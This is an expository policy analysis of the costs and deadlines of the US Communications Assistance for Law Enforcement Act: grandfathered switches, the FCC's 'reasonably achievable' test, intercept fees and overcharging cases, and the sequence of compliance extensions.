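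Judge Williams (2002), in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, held for the court that the government pays only to modify systems that a carrier already had and listed as inadequate. A carrier that later expands its network pays for the new capacity, and police can use whatever is available without paying a share. The association cited the House Judiciary Committee's statement that the government would pay "all capacity costs". Williams answered that this meant only capacity that the industry "must install" to meet police needs.

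The association warned that this would distort investment. A carrier building a new exchange might expect police to need ten simultaneous interceptions. If it built for only four instead of paying for all ten itself, it could report the shortfall after the FBI's next notice and count as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the other six. Williams did not dispute the logic, but found the statute clear enough to decide the question.

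In practice, a carrier that built too little capacity would probably have gained time but no money. The compliance fund apparently never paid for capacity, so a carrier waiting for a paid modification could have waited indefinitely. The delay still benefited the carrier, which had no duty to expand in the meantime. Williams's opinion does not name any carrier that had held back, and the incentive would have been weak wherever extra capacity was cheap.

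The court struck down the FBI's five-business-day deadline for expanding capacity. CALEA distinguishes between the number of interceptions police expected to run by October 1998 and a higher maximum that carriers had to be able to reach "expeditiously". The FBI based its deadline on how long carriers usually took to set up an individual wiretap, but Williams pointed out that ordering, installing and testing new hardware takes longer. A carrier with only five days to expand would in effect have to install the maximum capacity from the start, which erased the distinction Congress had made.

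The court also sent two of the FBI's counting rules back for a better explanation, but left them in force:

- The FBI did not distinguish between types of interception. Recording the content of a call can take up to five delivery channels because several people may be on the line, while recording the numbers dialed usually takes one. A requirement for ten interceptions could thus mean ten channels or fifty.
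- The FBI counted interceptions as simultaneous if they took place on the same day, even if each lasted only moments and none overlapped.

The FBI said it lacked the data to be more precise. Williams called this a "complete throwing up of hands" by an agency that had used statistical projections for the rest of the notice. Both rules risked making carriers provide more capacity than police would use, and a carrier would pay for the excess in any expansion after it had filed its list.

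### How long the old switches lasted

The capability exemption has no end date, so its length depends on how quickly carriers replace or upgrade their equipment. FBI figures in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2004 audit show a large difference between landline and wireless networks about nine years after the cutoff:

| Network | Switches from before the cutoff | Newer switches | Total | Older share |
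|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireline | 11,742 | 2,935 | 14,677 | 80% |
| Wireless | 317 | 1,799 | 2,116 | 15% |

In areas with a history of frequent wiretaps, 5,232 of the 6,502 wireline switches were installed before the cutoff, or 80 percent, the same as the overall wireline share.

Many of the exempt switches were fairly new at the 1995 cutoff and had years of service left, because the major telephone companies had mostly gone digital by 1993. Edwards's 1994 estimate of roughly 20,000 landline switches suggests that more than half of them were still working nine years later, though the 1994 estimate and the later count may not cover exactly the same equipment.

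How long the exemption lasts depends heavily on how long switches stay in service. Suppose switches last 20 years and a carrier's stock is evenly spread by age. The carrier retires 5 percent of the original stock each year, so 55 percent is still exempt after nine years, and it retires the last exempt switch after 20. If switches last only five years, the exemption ends within five years, even if nobody pays for any modifications.

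The wireless figure reflects growth as well as replacement, because wireless companies were also building new networks. Each switch they added reduced the older share, even if they retired no old ones. But this growth also moved telephone traffic onto equipment that had to comply. In 2002, more than 75 percent of the wiretaps in the federal courts' annual report were on portable devices such as cellular phones.

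The figures for older switches are an upper limit on how many were still exempt, because the FBI sorted switches by installation date and some of the older ones had probably lost their exemption through upgrades. The 2008 review says that carriers had by then upgraded or replaced "a significant portion" of the pre-1995 equipment, but it gives no number, which would have been hard to calculate without a definition of a significant upgrade.

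### Fairness and incentives

The case for an exemption is strong when a company bought equipment before it knew about the requirement, because it could not have considered the higher cost of a retrofit when deciding what to buy. The exemption also protected carriers from covering the shortfall if Congress provided too little money.

One commenter on the 1998 proposal argued that the Constitution required compensation because carriers were paying for something that benefited society as a whole. The FBI answered in the Federal Register that carriers could still use their equipment as they saw fit. A carrier that went ahead with an upgrade had presumably decided that the benefits were worth the costs, including losing eligibility for reimbursement.

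That answer may be good constitutional law, but it also implies that carriers had an incentive to put off upgrades. The incentive was probably small once the free software was available. The government later paid about $2,500 a switch for activation, and even if the full cost was a few times higher, few carriers would have kept an outdated switch to avoid it. The incentive could have been stronger in the mid-1990s, when estimates for upgrading a switch ran as high as $100,000 and nobody knew which upgrades would count.

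The bigger weakness was that a carrier could stay exempt just by continuing to use a switch that worked. The FBI had little leverage in negotiations because a carrier that rejected its offer lost nothing by waiting. Police also had no date by which they could expect the remaining switches to comply.

Congress could instead have protected existing investments for a limited time. If it had ended the exemption ten years after enactment, for example, up to 12,059 switches, 72 percent of the total in the FBI's figures, would have come under the ordinary rules in October 2004. Carriers would have had a decade to fit the work into their normal replacement plans, and the FBI would have negotiated over the rest from a stronger position.

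## The reasonably achievable test for newer equipment

A carrier could wait for the government to pay for wiretap features on a switch from 1994, but had to pay for them itself on a switch from 1996 unless the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". That phrase appears in three sections of CALEA and has a different meaning in each.

### Three meanings of one phrase

| Section | Who decides | What has to be achievable | What happens if it is not |
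|---|---|---|---|
| 107(c) | The FCC | Compliance using technology available within the compliance period | The carrier can get up to two more years |
| 108 | A court | Compliance using available technology, either now or if the carrier had acted in time | The court cannot order the carrier to comply |
| 109(b) | The FCC | Compliance without "significant difficulty or expense" for the carrier or its users | The government pays the additional cost or the carrier is excused |

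Section 107(c) depends mostly on whether the technology exists, and the FCC granted the September 1998 extension because the technology did not exist. Carriers' wealth did not affect that finding, although the FCC said in 2006 that it could consider finances and bargaining power when ruling on an individual extension.

Section 108 lets a court enforce CALEA if compliance "would have been reasonably achievable if timely action had been taken". A carrier therefore cannot ignore the law for years and then argue that its switch is too hard to modify at short notice. If the court issues an order, it must still allow a reasonable time to comply, considering the carrier's good faith, its responsibility for the delay and its ability to stay in business.

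As of March 2006, the FBI had never sought an enforcement order, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI explained that older equipment was exempt and that FCC extensions covered the rest. Another reason was that several state and local agencies didn't seek a wiretap order when they already knew the carrier couldn't carry it out.

Only section 109(b) makes cost the main issue, and only section 109(b) can move the bill to the government.

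### How section 109(b) works

The procedure has five steps:

1. A carrier or "any other interested person" petitions the FCC about equipment installed after January 1, 1995. The FCC notifies the Attorney General, who is a party to the case.
2. The FCC has one year to decide whether compliance would impose significant difficulty or expense on the carrier or the users of its systems. It must consider eleven factors.
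3. If the FCC finds compliance reasonably achievable, the carrier has to comply at its own expense.
4. If the FCC finds that it is not, the carrier can ask the Attorney General to pay the "additional reasonable costs" of making it so. The Attorney General may agree if Congress has appropriated the money.
5. If the Attorney General does not agree, the carrier counts as compliant for that equipment until it replaces or significantly upgrades it.

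The word "additional" limits what the government might pay. If a modification costs $500,000 and the carrier could reasonably afford $200,000, then on a plain reading the government would pay only the remaining $300,000.

If a carrier's petition succeeds, its newer switch is treated much like one from before the cutoff, and either the government pays or the carrier is excused. But the carrier has to prove its case first, which the owner of an older switch did not have to do. After Congress emptied the compliance fund in 2007, a successful petition would probably have led to an exemption, because the Attorney General had no dedicated money left to offer.

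The FCC (1999) first published guidance on the eleven factors in August 1999. It said much more about the evidence it expected in the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), an order that mainly concerned internet access and internet telephone companies:

| Factor | What the FCC expected in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Public safety and national security | Evidence from police, and the number of surveillance requests the carrier had received in the past five years |
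| Rates for basic home telephone service | Relevant only to certain rate-regulated telephone companies |
| Privacy of communications that police may not intercept | Proof that the possible solutions, including outside vendors' services, could not protect customers |
| Cost-effective ways of complying | Proof that every identified solution would impose significant difficulty or expense |
| Nature and cost of the equipment | An adverse effect on the carrier's facilities |
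| Operation of the equipment | A specific adverse effect on operations |
| National policy of encouraging new technology | A named service that the carrier could not launch or would have to withdraw |
| The carrier's financial resources | Balance sheets and a full analysis of available debt and equity; for small rural carriers, also government aid and loan guarantees |
| Competition | A specific and quantifiable harm |
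| Whether design began before January 1, 1995 | No special showing; the FCC expected this factor rarely to apply to internet services |
| Anything else the FCC considers appropriate | Decided case by case |

The design-date factor partly addresses the industry's complaint about identical switches installed a day apart. The owner of the later switch could argue for an exemption on the grounds that the manufacturer had designed it before CALEA's cutoff, but the exemption was not automatic.

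The five-year count of surveillance requests could help a rural carrier that police had seldom or never asked for a wiretap, because the public would lose little if the FCC granted its petition. But the FCC could also give great weight to the possibility of one important future case.

### The cost check on the standard

Section 109(b) deals with particular equipment, but CALEA also addresses the cost of the technical standard for the whole industry. If the FCC changes that standard under section 107(b), its version must meet CALEA's requirements "by cost-effective methods" and minimize the cost to residential customers.

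In 1999 the FCC added features from the FBI's "punch list" to the industry's J-Standard. Industry associations and privacy groups challenged four of them. The D.C. Circuit vacated all four in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) and sent them back to the FCC. The FCC had not explained why the features fell within CALEA's definition of call-identifying information, and it had not justified their cost. It had also not explained how it would protect privacy when collecting digits dialed after a call connects.

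Estimates for the J-Standard alone ran as high as $4 billion. The FCC relied on a much lower estimate from five manufacturers, which expected to earn $916 million from the J-Standard and another $414 million from the punch list. It acknowledged that these figures left out some of the carriers' costs. It compared the cost of each punch-list feature with the cost of the whole J-Standard and concluded that each cost was "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion".

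The D.C. Circuit asked the FCC to justify its decision on the punch list, which added more than 45 percent to the cost of the J-Standard. Asked whether 90 percent would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer answered, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise." The court found the decision arbitrary and capricious because the FCC had not compared the features with other ways of getting the same information, explained how it measured cost-effectiveness, or estimated the effect on telephone bills.

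The 45 percent figure somewhat overstates the cost in dispute, since the four disputed features accounted for $277 million, or 30 percent of the manufacturers' figure for the J-Standard. But the court's objection would apply equally to 30 percent, because the court held only that the FCC had not rationally explained why the features didn't cost too much.

The FCC restored all four in April 2002. The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) gives these figures, again based on the manufacturers' expected revenue:

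| Feature | All carriers, $ million | Wireline carriers only, $ million | One-time cost per wireline household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits dialed after a call connects | 121 | 60 | 61–63 cents |
| Notice that someone has joined, left or been put on hold in a conference call | 64 | 22 | 22–23 cents |
| Notice that the suspect has used a feature such as call forwarding | 35 | 8 | 8 cents |
| Network signals such as ringing, busy tones and message lights | 57 | 27 | 28 cents |
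| **Total** | **277** | **117** | **About $1.20** |

This time the FCC defined its test, saying a method is cost-effective if it is the cheapest of two or more ways of doing the same thing. If there is nothing to compare it with, the FCC would look at other measures, including the burden on carriers. It declined to weigh each feature's costs against its benefits because it thought Congress had already done so when it wrote CALEA's requirements.

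The FCC never compared prices because it found no acceptable alternative to any of the four features. For the dialed digits, AT&T had suggested that police could extract the numbers themselves, and cited an FBI estimate that this would cost them up to $20 million a year. The FCC rejected this on privacy grounds because police would have to receive the entire call to find the digits. It also rejected serving an order on the long-distance company that received the digits. A suspect could go through several companies in one call, and police would have to identify each before approaching the next.

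These objections are reasonable, but they meant that price played no part in the choice. But AT&T's alternative was not clearly cheaper in the long run. At $20 million a year, police spending would have reached the manufacturers' $121 million in about six years, although the $121 million leaves out other costs to carriers.

With no alternatives left, the FCC gave five reasons why the features were still cost-effective:

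- The FBI's software purchases covered more than 90 percent of switches.
- Most carriers could install the features during routine upgrades.
- Five manufacturers had put all the required features into one software release, so leaving some out might save nothing.
- Carriers could recover part of their capital costs by charging police for wiretaps, a position the FCC reversed in 2006.
- Equipment from before the 1995 cutoff was largely exempt.

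The arguments about routine upgrades and combined software are the strongest because those practices could reduce the total cost. The software purchases and charges to police only changed who paid. The 1995 exemption reduced spending by leaving some switches without the features.

The FBI had also helped create the situation the FCC relied on. By November 2000, the Justice Department had signed contracts with four manufacturers covering 85 percent of the country's switches (Gregson 2000, *DOJ/FBI*). The wireless industry's association worried that carriers would adopt the disputed features before anyone had settled whether they were lawful. By 2002 the manufacturers had developed much of the software, so dropping the features would have saved less than leaving them out in 1999.

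The FCC calculated that even if carriers passed on the whole $277 million to customers, the average would be about $1.20 per wireline household and $1.45 per wireless subscriber, or a few cents a month. These averages cover only what manufacturers expected to earn. BellSouth estimated that the six required features would cost it between $193 million and $286 million, but the Justice Department and the FBI dismissed that estimate as not credible. The FCC also conceded that rural customers would probably pay more than average, because their carriers had fewer customers to share the cost.

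The FCC said carriers that could not afford a feature could turn to section 109, which it called "an ultimate check on cost considerations", but four years later it made section 109 very hard to use.

### What the FCC required in 2006

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to set criteria for excusing carriers or giving them more time. In September 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband internet providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It gave them until May 14, 2007, to comply, although some of the technical standards did not exist yet.

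In the 2006 order, the FCC concluded that Congress had meant section 109(b) for "extraordinary cases". A petitioning carrier had to examine every possible solution and show that each would impose significant difficulty or expense. These solutions included manufacturers' other products, sharing equipment with other carriers, and using "trusted third parties" (outside vendors that carry out wiretaps on a carrier's behalf). If the FCC knew of a solution that the petition left out, it would probably dismiss the petition.

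The FCC had a good reason for this rule, since carriers were free to choose their own solution and the government should not have to pay for an expensive one if a cheaper one would do. But a company with only a few engineers would have difficulty reviewing "every possible solution."

Even if the industry had no standard or manufacturers had nothing to sell, a carrier still had to show that it had made sustained efforts to find or develop its own solution, and that this solution would also cost too much. Many companies objected. The FCC replied that it could not find compliance unachievable unless the carrier had seriously looked for a way to achieve it. It conceded only that a small rural carrier that lacked both money and a standard might need to present just one genuine solution.

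The FCC said it would give more weight to national security and public safety than to the other factors. It also required details of the costs directly related to CALEA and warned that a general claim that they were "too high" would not be enough.

Small carriers asked to file joint petitions, which would have let them share the work and the $5,200 filing fee. The FCC refused because each carrier had different equipment and finances, so it would have had to split a joint petition up again to decide it.

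Filing a petition also did not extend the carrier's deadline. The FCC expected that few carriers, if any, could show the effort needed for a successful petition before the 18-month compliance period ended. The agency then had a year to decide, so a carrier that waited until it had a strong case could be out of compliance for up to a year, even if it won. In the same order, the FCC claimed the power to fine carriers itself, without waiting for a wiretap to fail. It had also ruled out section 107(c) extensions for anything deployed on or after October 25, 1998, so most internet companies had no other way to get relief.

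### An illustrative cost comparison

The FCC suggested that carriers compare solutions by present value. A payment due in five years counts for less than the same payment today, because the carrier can invest the money in the meantime. This matters when one solution requires a large purchase now and another charges monthly fees.

One internet telephone company told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that its vendor's prices were about $100,000 to develop a solution, then $14,000 to $15,000 a month, plus $2,000 for each intercept. These prices did not include the company's own programming work.

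Suppose the company could instead buy its own equipment for $650,000 and run it for $60,000 a year. Those two figures are invented for this example. Assume also that:

- the monthly fee is $14,500, or $174,000 a year;
- police request five intercepts a year, which adds $10,000;
- both solutions last five years and the equipment is then worth nothing;
- the company makes the yearly payments at the end of each year;
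- the discount rate is 8 percent;
- police do not reimburse anything, and the company's programming costs are the same either way.

At 8 percent, $1 a year for five years has a present value of (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) / 0.08, or about $3.993. The comparison is then:

| | Outside vendor | Own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $100,000 | $650,000 |
| Yearly cost | $184,000 | $60,000 |
| Simple five-year total | $1,020,000 | $950,000 |
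| Present value | $835,000 | $890,000 |

Buying the equipment costs $70,000 less if the company simply adds up the payments, but using the vendor costs about $55,000 less in present value, because the company pays most of the vendor's charges later. If both solutions lasted six years instead, buying would cost about $23,000 less.

To win its petition, the company would have to show that the $650,000 purchase, the alternative of $835,000 spread over five years, and any other solution on the market would each be a significant expense. The order sets no dollar amount or share of revenue at which an expense becomes significant.

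Very little of the vendor's price depends on how often police use the service. With no intercepts, the present value would still be $795,000. With five, the total works out to about $209,000 a year, or $21 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers and 21 cents for one with a million. Any large fixed fee costs small companies the most per customer, although vendors may have charged them less.

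### Small carriers and public money

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that by March 2006 the FCC had granted hundreds of extensions under section 107(c) but had never granted relief under section 109. The FCC seems not to have granted any section 109 relief since then, though this is hard to confirm because it treats the petitions as confidential.

The lack of grants before 2006 is weak evidence that the test was too strict, because it could mean either that the FCC rejected every petition or that hardly anyone filed one. Carriers had little reason to file when they could get a two-year extension more easily and the FBI's free software covered most switches. The FCC was still telling carriers in 2004 that some might have valid claims under section 109.

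The 2006 rules provide better evidence. Commenters had told the FCC that carriers with fewer subscribers were less able to afford compliance, and the FCC answered that section 109(b) was their remedy. But to use it, a carrier had to survey every solution, complete a full financial analysis and risk penalties while the FCC decided. The $5,200 fee was minor by comparison, at less than 1 percent of the vendor's price in the example above.

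The strict test mainly protected police access. Under a looser test, the Attorney General could still have declined to pay, which would have cost taxpayers nothing but left police with more networks they couldn't tap. The argument that a looser test would have moved private costs onto taxpayers and weakened carriers' incentive to look for cheaper solutions is therefore only partly convincing. The strict test also kept costs off the federal budget, but carriers could pass them on to their customers, who are members of the public too.

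On balance, the FCC was right to make large carriers prove their case and right not to excuse a whole industry because a standard was late, but it was too hard on small carriers. Carriers using the same model of switch would often have had the same technical options, so the FCC could have accepted joint evidence about those options and examined each company's finances separately. The statute gives the FCC up to a year to rule, so it could also have promised small carriers a decision within a few months.

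## What carriers, subscribers and police paid outside the fund

The compliance fund paid carriers $7.5 million to deploy, activate and test wiretap software. Four carriers told federal auditors they had spent more than ten times that amount in total. Police agencies also paid fees for each wiretap and covered the cost of the lines and equipment they needed to receive it.

### What carriers spent

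For its 2006 audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General interviewed ten carrier officials. All of them said that their companies were committed to CALEA but that costs would hinder full compliance. Four telephone companies gave figures for their spending:

| Carrier | Reported spending | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless | About $14 million | $14 million |
| Wireless | About $40 million | $40 million |
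| Wireline | Nearly $24,000 a switch on 747 switches | About $17.9 million |
| Wireline | Over $33,000 a switch on 222 switches | Over $7.3 million |

The Inspector General did not audit these figures and warned that they are not comparable because carriers' networks vary greatly in size and type of switch. The carriers also had a reason to emphasize their costs, since the FCC was then deciding who should pay them.

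The wireless carriers had installed virtually all of their equipment after the 1995 cutoff, so they could not recover its cost from the FBI. One carrier spent most of its $14 million on intercepting digital mobile calls and packet-mode service, which sends communications as separate packets of data. Another spent $40 million, or at least about $75,000 a switch, since the three wireless carriers in the audit each had between 163 and 535 switches.

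The wireline switch counts match those of two carriers in the audit's compliance figures. One had made all 747 of its switches compliant, including 634 from before the cutoff. The other had made all 222 of its newer switches compliant, but only one of its 290 older ones. If these are the same companies, the second did little more than the law required, while the first probably modified hundreds of switches that were still exempt. Both reported spending at least about ten times as much per switch as the FBI paid Verizon and BellSouth. Their figures may include hardware and support costs that the FBI would not cover.

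Carriers also complained of costs that are harder to measure. Some had to spend significant sums fixing faulty wiretap software after the manufacturer delivered it. A wireless carrier and an internet telephone company moved staff off revenue-producing work. The internet company also feared that the government would require wiretap features in every new service before launch, which would put it at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that CALEA did not cover.

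### What subscribers paid

In their March 2004 petition, federal law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to confirm that carriers had to pay for newer equipment. They also wanted rules that let carriers recover the money from customers, so that carriers could no longer use cost as an excuse for delay.

The FCC summarized the industry's response that August. The United States Telecom Association said the costs should not fall only on a carrier or its customers. BellSouth argued that Congress had not intended "to tax the communications industry or consumers" for the best surveillance system police could imagine. Verizon and SBC supported letting carriers pass on their costs. Rural carriers objected that this would be expensive for their customers, and one group wanted a funding source in place before any new requirement.

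The FCC asked whether a flat monthly charge on telephone bills would be fairer, since the public benefits from surveillance of criminals and terrorists. In May 2006 it rejected the charge. Carriers could absorb their costs or recover some of them from subscribers, and how they could recover them depended on whether the government regulated their rates.

Wireless companies and other carriers with unregulated prices could raise them to recover their costs, as far as the market allowed. They could probably pass on a cost that all their competitors shared, but a company with unusually high costs would risk losing customers if it raised its prices to cover them.

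The established local telephone companies needed permission to raise their rates. A section of the Communications Act, which PolicyRisk's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act Compliance* reproduces, lets a carrier petition the FCC to adjust its charges. The FCC can agree if the costs are reasonable and recovering them is consistent with the public interest. But regulators first had to divide CALEA costs between interstate service, which the FCC regulates, and service within a state. The FCC had asked a board of federal and state regulators to recommend a method by August 2005, and was still waiting for the recommendation in May 2006.

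In 2002 the FCC interpreted CALEA's protection for residential customers as covering only customers of wireline companies, because the government did not regulate wireless rates. When CALEA passed in 1994, about 94 million households had telephones and 24 million people subscribed to wireless service. By the end of 2000, the number of wireless subscribers had more than quadrupled to 109.5 million, exceeding the number of households with telephones. The FCC's interpretation was reasonable for 1994, but it left out this much larger group of customers.

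The FCC rejected a national surcharge and a shared pool of money because either would add to carriers' administrative work and give them little incentive to keep costs down. The incentive argument is convincing if the scheme pays each carrier whatever it spends. It is weaker for a fixed charge per line, because a carrier that spent less could keep the difference.

But a fixed charge would not have solved the problem for small carriers. If compliance costs $24,000 a switch, a carrier with 20,000 lines on that switch needs $1.20 per line, while a carrier with 1,000 lines needs $24. A uniform charge of $1.20 would raise only $1,200 for the smaller carrier. A pool could have covered the rest with money from customers elsewhere, perhaps with a cap on each carrier's claim to limit waste. The FCC instead left small carriers to file section 109(b) petitions.

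### What carriers charged the police

Carriers recover their reasonable expenses by billing police an *intercept charge* for each wiretap. They also charge for each pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials but not the conversation.

These charges were the main complaint about CALEA among police interviewed by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. A wiretap with CALEA features cost about $2,200, compared with about $250 for a traditional one. One official complained that "the carriers do less work but it costs approximately 10 times as much". Setting up a wiretap had indeed become easier. Carrier and police staff once had to be at the switch, and intercepted data could take weeks to arrive. With CALEA software, a carrier could set up wiretaps across its network from one location, often within a day.

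The Inspector General reported that wireless carriers' base fees for a 60-day pen register or a 30-day wiretap ranged from $250 to $3,100, although its figures also include one wiretap fee of $100. One carrier charged a Nevada agency $600 for a wiretap and two California agencies $1,775 and $2,600. Some carriers charged extra for activity reports or for each additional switch.

Most agencies had to pay again when a court extended an order. One official said a typical case had five or six targets. If six targets had one telephone each and every wiretap was extended once for 30 days, an agency would pay for 12 wiretap periods. That would cost $3,000 at $250 per period, or $26,400 at $2,200.

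Carriers had a reasonable defense of their bills. One told the auditors that it charged mostly for overtime and to recover its spending on hardware and software. It considered recovering these capital costs entirely proper and expected them to grow. The FCC had also considered such recovery proper in 2002.

A high fee also did not prove that a carrier was making a profit. If a carrier spends $24,000 on a switch and spreads the cost over ten years, it needs to recover $2,400 a year, before interest and labor. That comes to $120 per wiretap if police order 20 a year, but $1,200 if they order two. Pricing this way can also lead police to order fewer wiretaps, and the carrier then has to raise the fee again to recover the same amount.

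The FCC reversed its position in May 2006, two months after the audit. Carriers could bill police for the cost of carrying out a wiretap, even one that used CALEA equipment, but not for developing, installing or deploying the equipment or for modifying their networks to meet CALEA's requirements. The FCC reasoned that Congress had already decided in section 109 who would pay those costs, and it agreed with the Justice Department that recovering them through wiretap fees would be an "end-run" around the Act.

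This was a sensible way to divide the costs. Once a carrier has built the capability, another wiretap costs it relatively little, and a fee close to that cost lets police use the equipment they need. The best argument for higher fees is that they make police budgets reflect more of the cost of surveillance, while higher telephone bills hide it. But the fees did not make the cost very visible either, because carriers would not itemize the bills they sent police.

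### A limit that police could not check

The Inspector General could not tell from the invoices whether carriers were charging for capital costs. Prosecutors had little chance to dispute a bill during an investigation because the wiretap orders were under seal. One official said they had no time to pursue billing disputes after a case ended.

Sprint's fees show how hard the FCC's rule was to enforce. In July 2006, Sprint stopped including depreciation on its CALEA equipment in its intercept charges. But *United States' Complaint* (2014), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, alleged that Sprint kept charging for financing the equipment, including interest, returns to shareholders and related taxes. The government said this inflated Sprint's charges by about 58 percent and cost federal agencies more than $21 million between January 2007 and July 2010.

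The complaint lists $37.7 million in payments by six agencies, and 58 percent of that is $21.9 million. The government therefore probably meant that financing made up 58 percent of the bills, not that it added 58 percent to the legitimate cost. If so, more than half of what these agencies paid was for building the capability, even after Sprint had removed depreciation. The share would have been higher before 2006.

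Sprint removed the financing costs and lowered its fees in August 2010. It settled the overcharging case without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sprint to pay $15.5 million to settle wiretap overcharging case* (2015). Another wireless carrier, Cricket, agreed to pay $2.17 million over charges from 2007 to 2010, according to *Cricket Communications, Inc. To Pay $2.1 Million For Overcharging Law Enforcement Agencies*.

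A private lawsuit was less successful. In 2009 John Prather, a former head of New York's Organized Crime Task Force, sued AT&T, Verizon, Qwest and Sprint on the government's behalf, alleging that wiretap charges had risen tenfold after CALEA. Breyer (2013), in *Prather v. AT&T Inc. et al*, dismissed the case because Prather had no direct knowledge of fraud and had not come forward voluntarily, as the law required. Prather had seen one invoice from before CALEA and between two and five from after it, and did not know the carriers' internal costs. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Sessions (2017), in *Prather v. AT&T*. The case shows that even an experienced prosecutor could learn little about the fees from the bills. The dismissal did not settle whether the fees were too high.

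### Lines and listening rooms

Police also had to pay to receive what a carrier intercepted. CALEA specifies what carriers must deliver but not the type of connection, so different carriers used different methods. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General collected these costs:

| What police needed | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary telephone line for dial-out delivery | $60 a line |
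| T-1 line, a high-capacity circuit that can carry 24 calls | About $1,300 to install, plus $575 to $1,800 a month at one agency |
| Wireroom, where police record and listen to intercepted calls | Hundreds of thousands to several million dollars to equip |
| Wireroom maintenance | About $30,000 a year |

One wireroom the auditors visited had eight workstations and three servers, and could handle eight ordinary wiretaps at once. Of the 82 agencies in the Inspector General's survey that conducted electronic surveillance, 48 had their own wireroom. Others could share or borrow one from another agency, but they still had to pay the carriers' fees.

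The delivery method could make a compliant switch too expensive to use. Two wireline carriers told a California agency that it would need a T-1 line to each of their switches, about 225 in all. Installation would have cost $292,500, and keeping all the lines would have cost another $129,000 to $405,000 a month at the rates in the table. About 70 percent of the agency's wiretaps were on wireless phones, which would not have used these lines. The agency continued to use traditional wiretaps on wireline phones, and so did a Florida agency that faced the same demand from one of the carriers.

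Dial-out was much cheaper and took only two or three days to connect, but an ordinary telephone line could not carry all the CALEA features. Police also liked internet connections because one connection could serve several purposes. But some carriers offered only T-1 delivery.

### Capabilities that went unused

In the same survey, 31 of the 82 agencies said carriers' fees limited how many intercepts they conducted. Sixteen said the same of the cost of buying equipment, and 11 of the cost of maintaining it.

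Another 641 agencies said they had conducted no electronic surveillance in 2004. Most (526) said they had not needed it. Far more said they could not afford it (146) than said a carrier had been unable to carry it out (eight). The last figure probably understates technical problems, since an agency that never tried to order a wiretap would not know whether the carrier could provide one.

Wireline carriers saw little demand for the CALEA features they had built. Four carriers in areas with many wiretaps reported that the share of their intercept orders requiring these features from 2002 to 2004 ranged from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent. The share was less than 1 percent for the carrier whose switch count matches the $17.9 million in spending.

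High prices explain only part of this. Police also told the auditors that some carriers did not comply and that some investigations needed only a traditional wiretap. The audit does not separate these reasons, so it cannot show how many more orders a lower fee would have produced. But an agency that could get the conversation itself for $250 had little reason to pay $2,200 unless it needed the extra features.

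## How the deadlines were set and extended

CALEA gave carriers four years to make their networks ready for wiretaps. By 2004, the FCC had set separate deadlines for the industry's J-Standard, the FBI's punch list and packet-mode communications, and had moved all of them. That year, almost ten years after the law passed, about 400 carriers asked for more time, until June 2006.

### The sequence of dates

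Some extensions applied to the whole industry and others only to carriers that petitioned for them, so carriers could face different deadlines for the same capability.

| Deadline | What it covered | What set or moved it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 25, 1998 (the audits print October 28) | Section 103 capabilities, all carriers | The Act allowed four years from enactment | Congress |
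| June 30, 2000 | Core J-Standard, all carriers | No compliant equipment was on the market in 1998 | FCC, section 107(c) |
| June 30, 2002 | Core J-Standard, carriers that petitioned | Equipment was less widely available than the industry had expected | FCC, section 107(c), after consulting the FBI |
| September 30, 2001 | Six punch-list features | The FCC added them to the standard in August 1999 | FCC, section 107(b) |
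| June 30, 2002 | Six punch-list features | An appeals court had sent four of them back to the FCC | FCC, which suspended the 2001 date and set this one in April 2002 |
| June 30, 2004 | J-Standard and punch list, carriers that petitioned | Carriers filed new petitions in 2002 | FCC, preliminary extensions under section 107(c) |
| June 30, 2006 | J-Standard and punch list, carriers that petitioned | Carriers filed new petitions in 2004, and the FCC had not ruled on them by early 2006 | FCC, preliminary extensions under section 107(c) |
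| September 30, 2001 | Packet-mode, wireline and wireless telephone carriers | The FCC required it in August 1999 | FCC |
| November 19, 2001 | Packet-mode, the same carriers | The FCC gave them a few weeks to comply or petition | FCC |
| November 19, 2003 | Packet-mode, carriers that petitioned | Filing a complete petition brought up to two years | FCC, preliminary extensions under section 107(c) |
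| January 30, 2004 | Packet-mode, carriers with pending petitions | The FCC could not decide the petitions in time | Two FCC bureaus, section 107(c) |
| May 14, 2007 | Broadband and internet telephone providers | The FCC allowed 18 months after its 2005 order took effect | FCC |

### The first extension

The FCC moved the original deadline in its 1998 order, *Petition for the Extension of the Compliance Date under Section 107*. In March 1998, AT&T Wireless and the manufacturers Lucent and Ericsson had asked for two more years, and more than 20 other petitions followed.

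The FBI opposed a general extension. It pointed out that under CALEA a carrier must comply even without a technical standard, and it read the Act as allowing extensions only for individual companies. Instead, it offered to sign agreements with manufacturers and carriers, promising not to sue them if they promised to develop and use compliant equipment.

The FCC agreed that the lack of a standard was no excuse, but found that equipment meeting the J-Standard would not be available by October 1998. Since this was true for every carrier, the FCC saw no point in ruling on what might be thousands of identical petitions. It rejected the FBI's agreements because state and local police could still sue a carrier that had signed one, and because the agreements would let the FBI extend the deadline at will.

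It calculated the new date as follows:

1. The industry adopted the J-Standard in December 1997.
2. Manufacturers needed about two years to turn a standard into equipment, which gave December 31, 1999.
3. Carriers needed six months to buy, test and install it, which gave June 30, 2000.

The third step was optimistic. Two industry associations had asked for 12 months because the largest carriers would need that long to modify all their switches. The FCC answered that the need was urgent and that some carriers could finish sooner. Its second point was a reason to expect smaller carriers to meet the date, but not the largest ones.

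The deadline covered only the core of the J-Standard, meaning the features that nobody had challenged. Many carriers had wanted a deadline two years after the FCC settled the dispute over the other features. The FCC said it had no power to grant this, because the Act caps each extension at two years from the day it is granted. The FCC settled the standard in April 2002, so the carriers' proposal would have set the deadline at April 2004. The extensions it later granted gave hundreds of carriers until June 2004, two months beyond that date.

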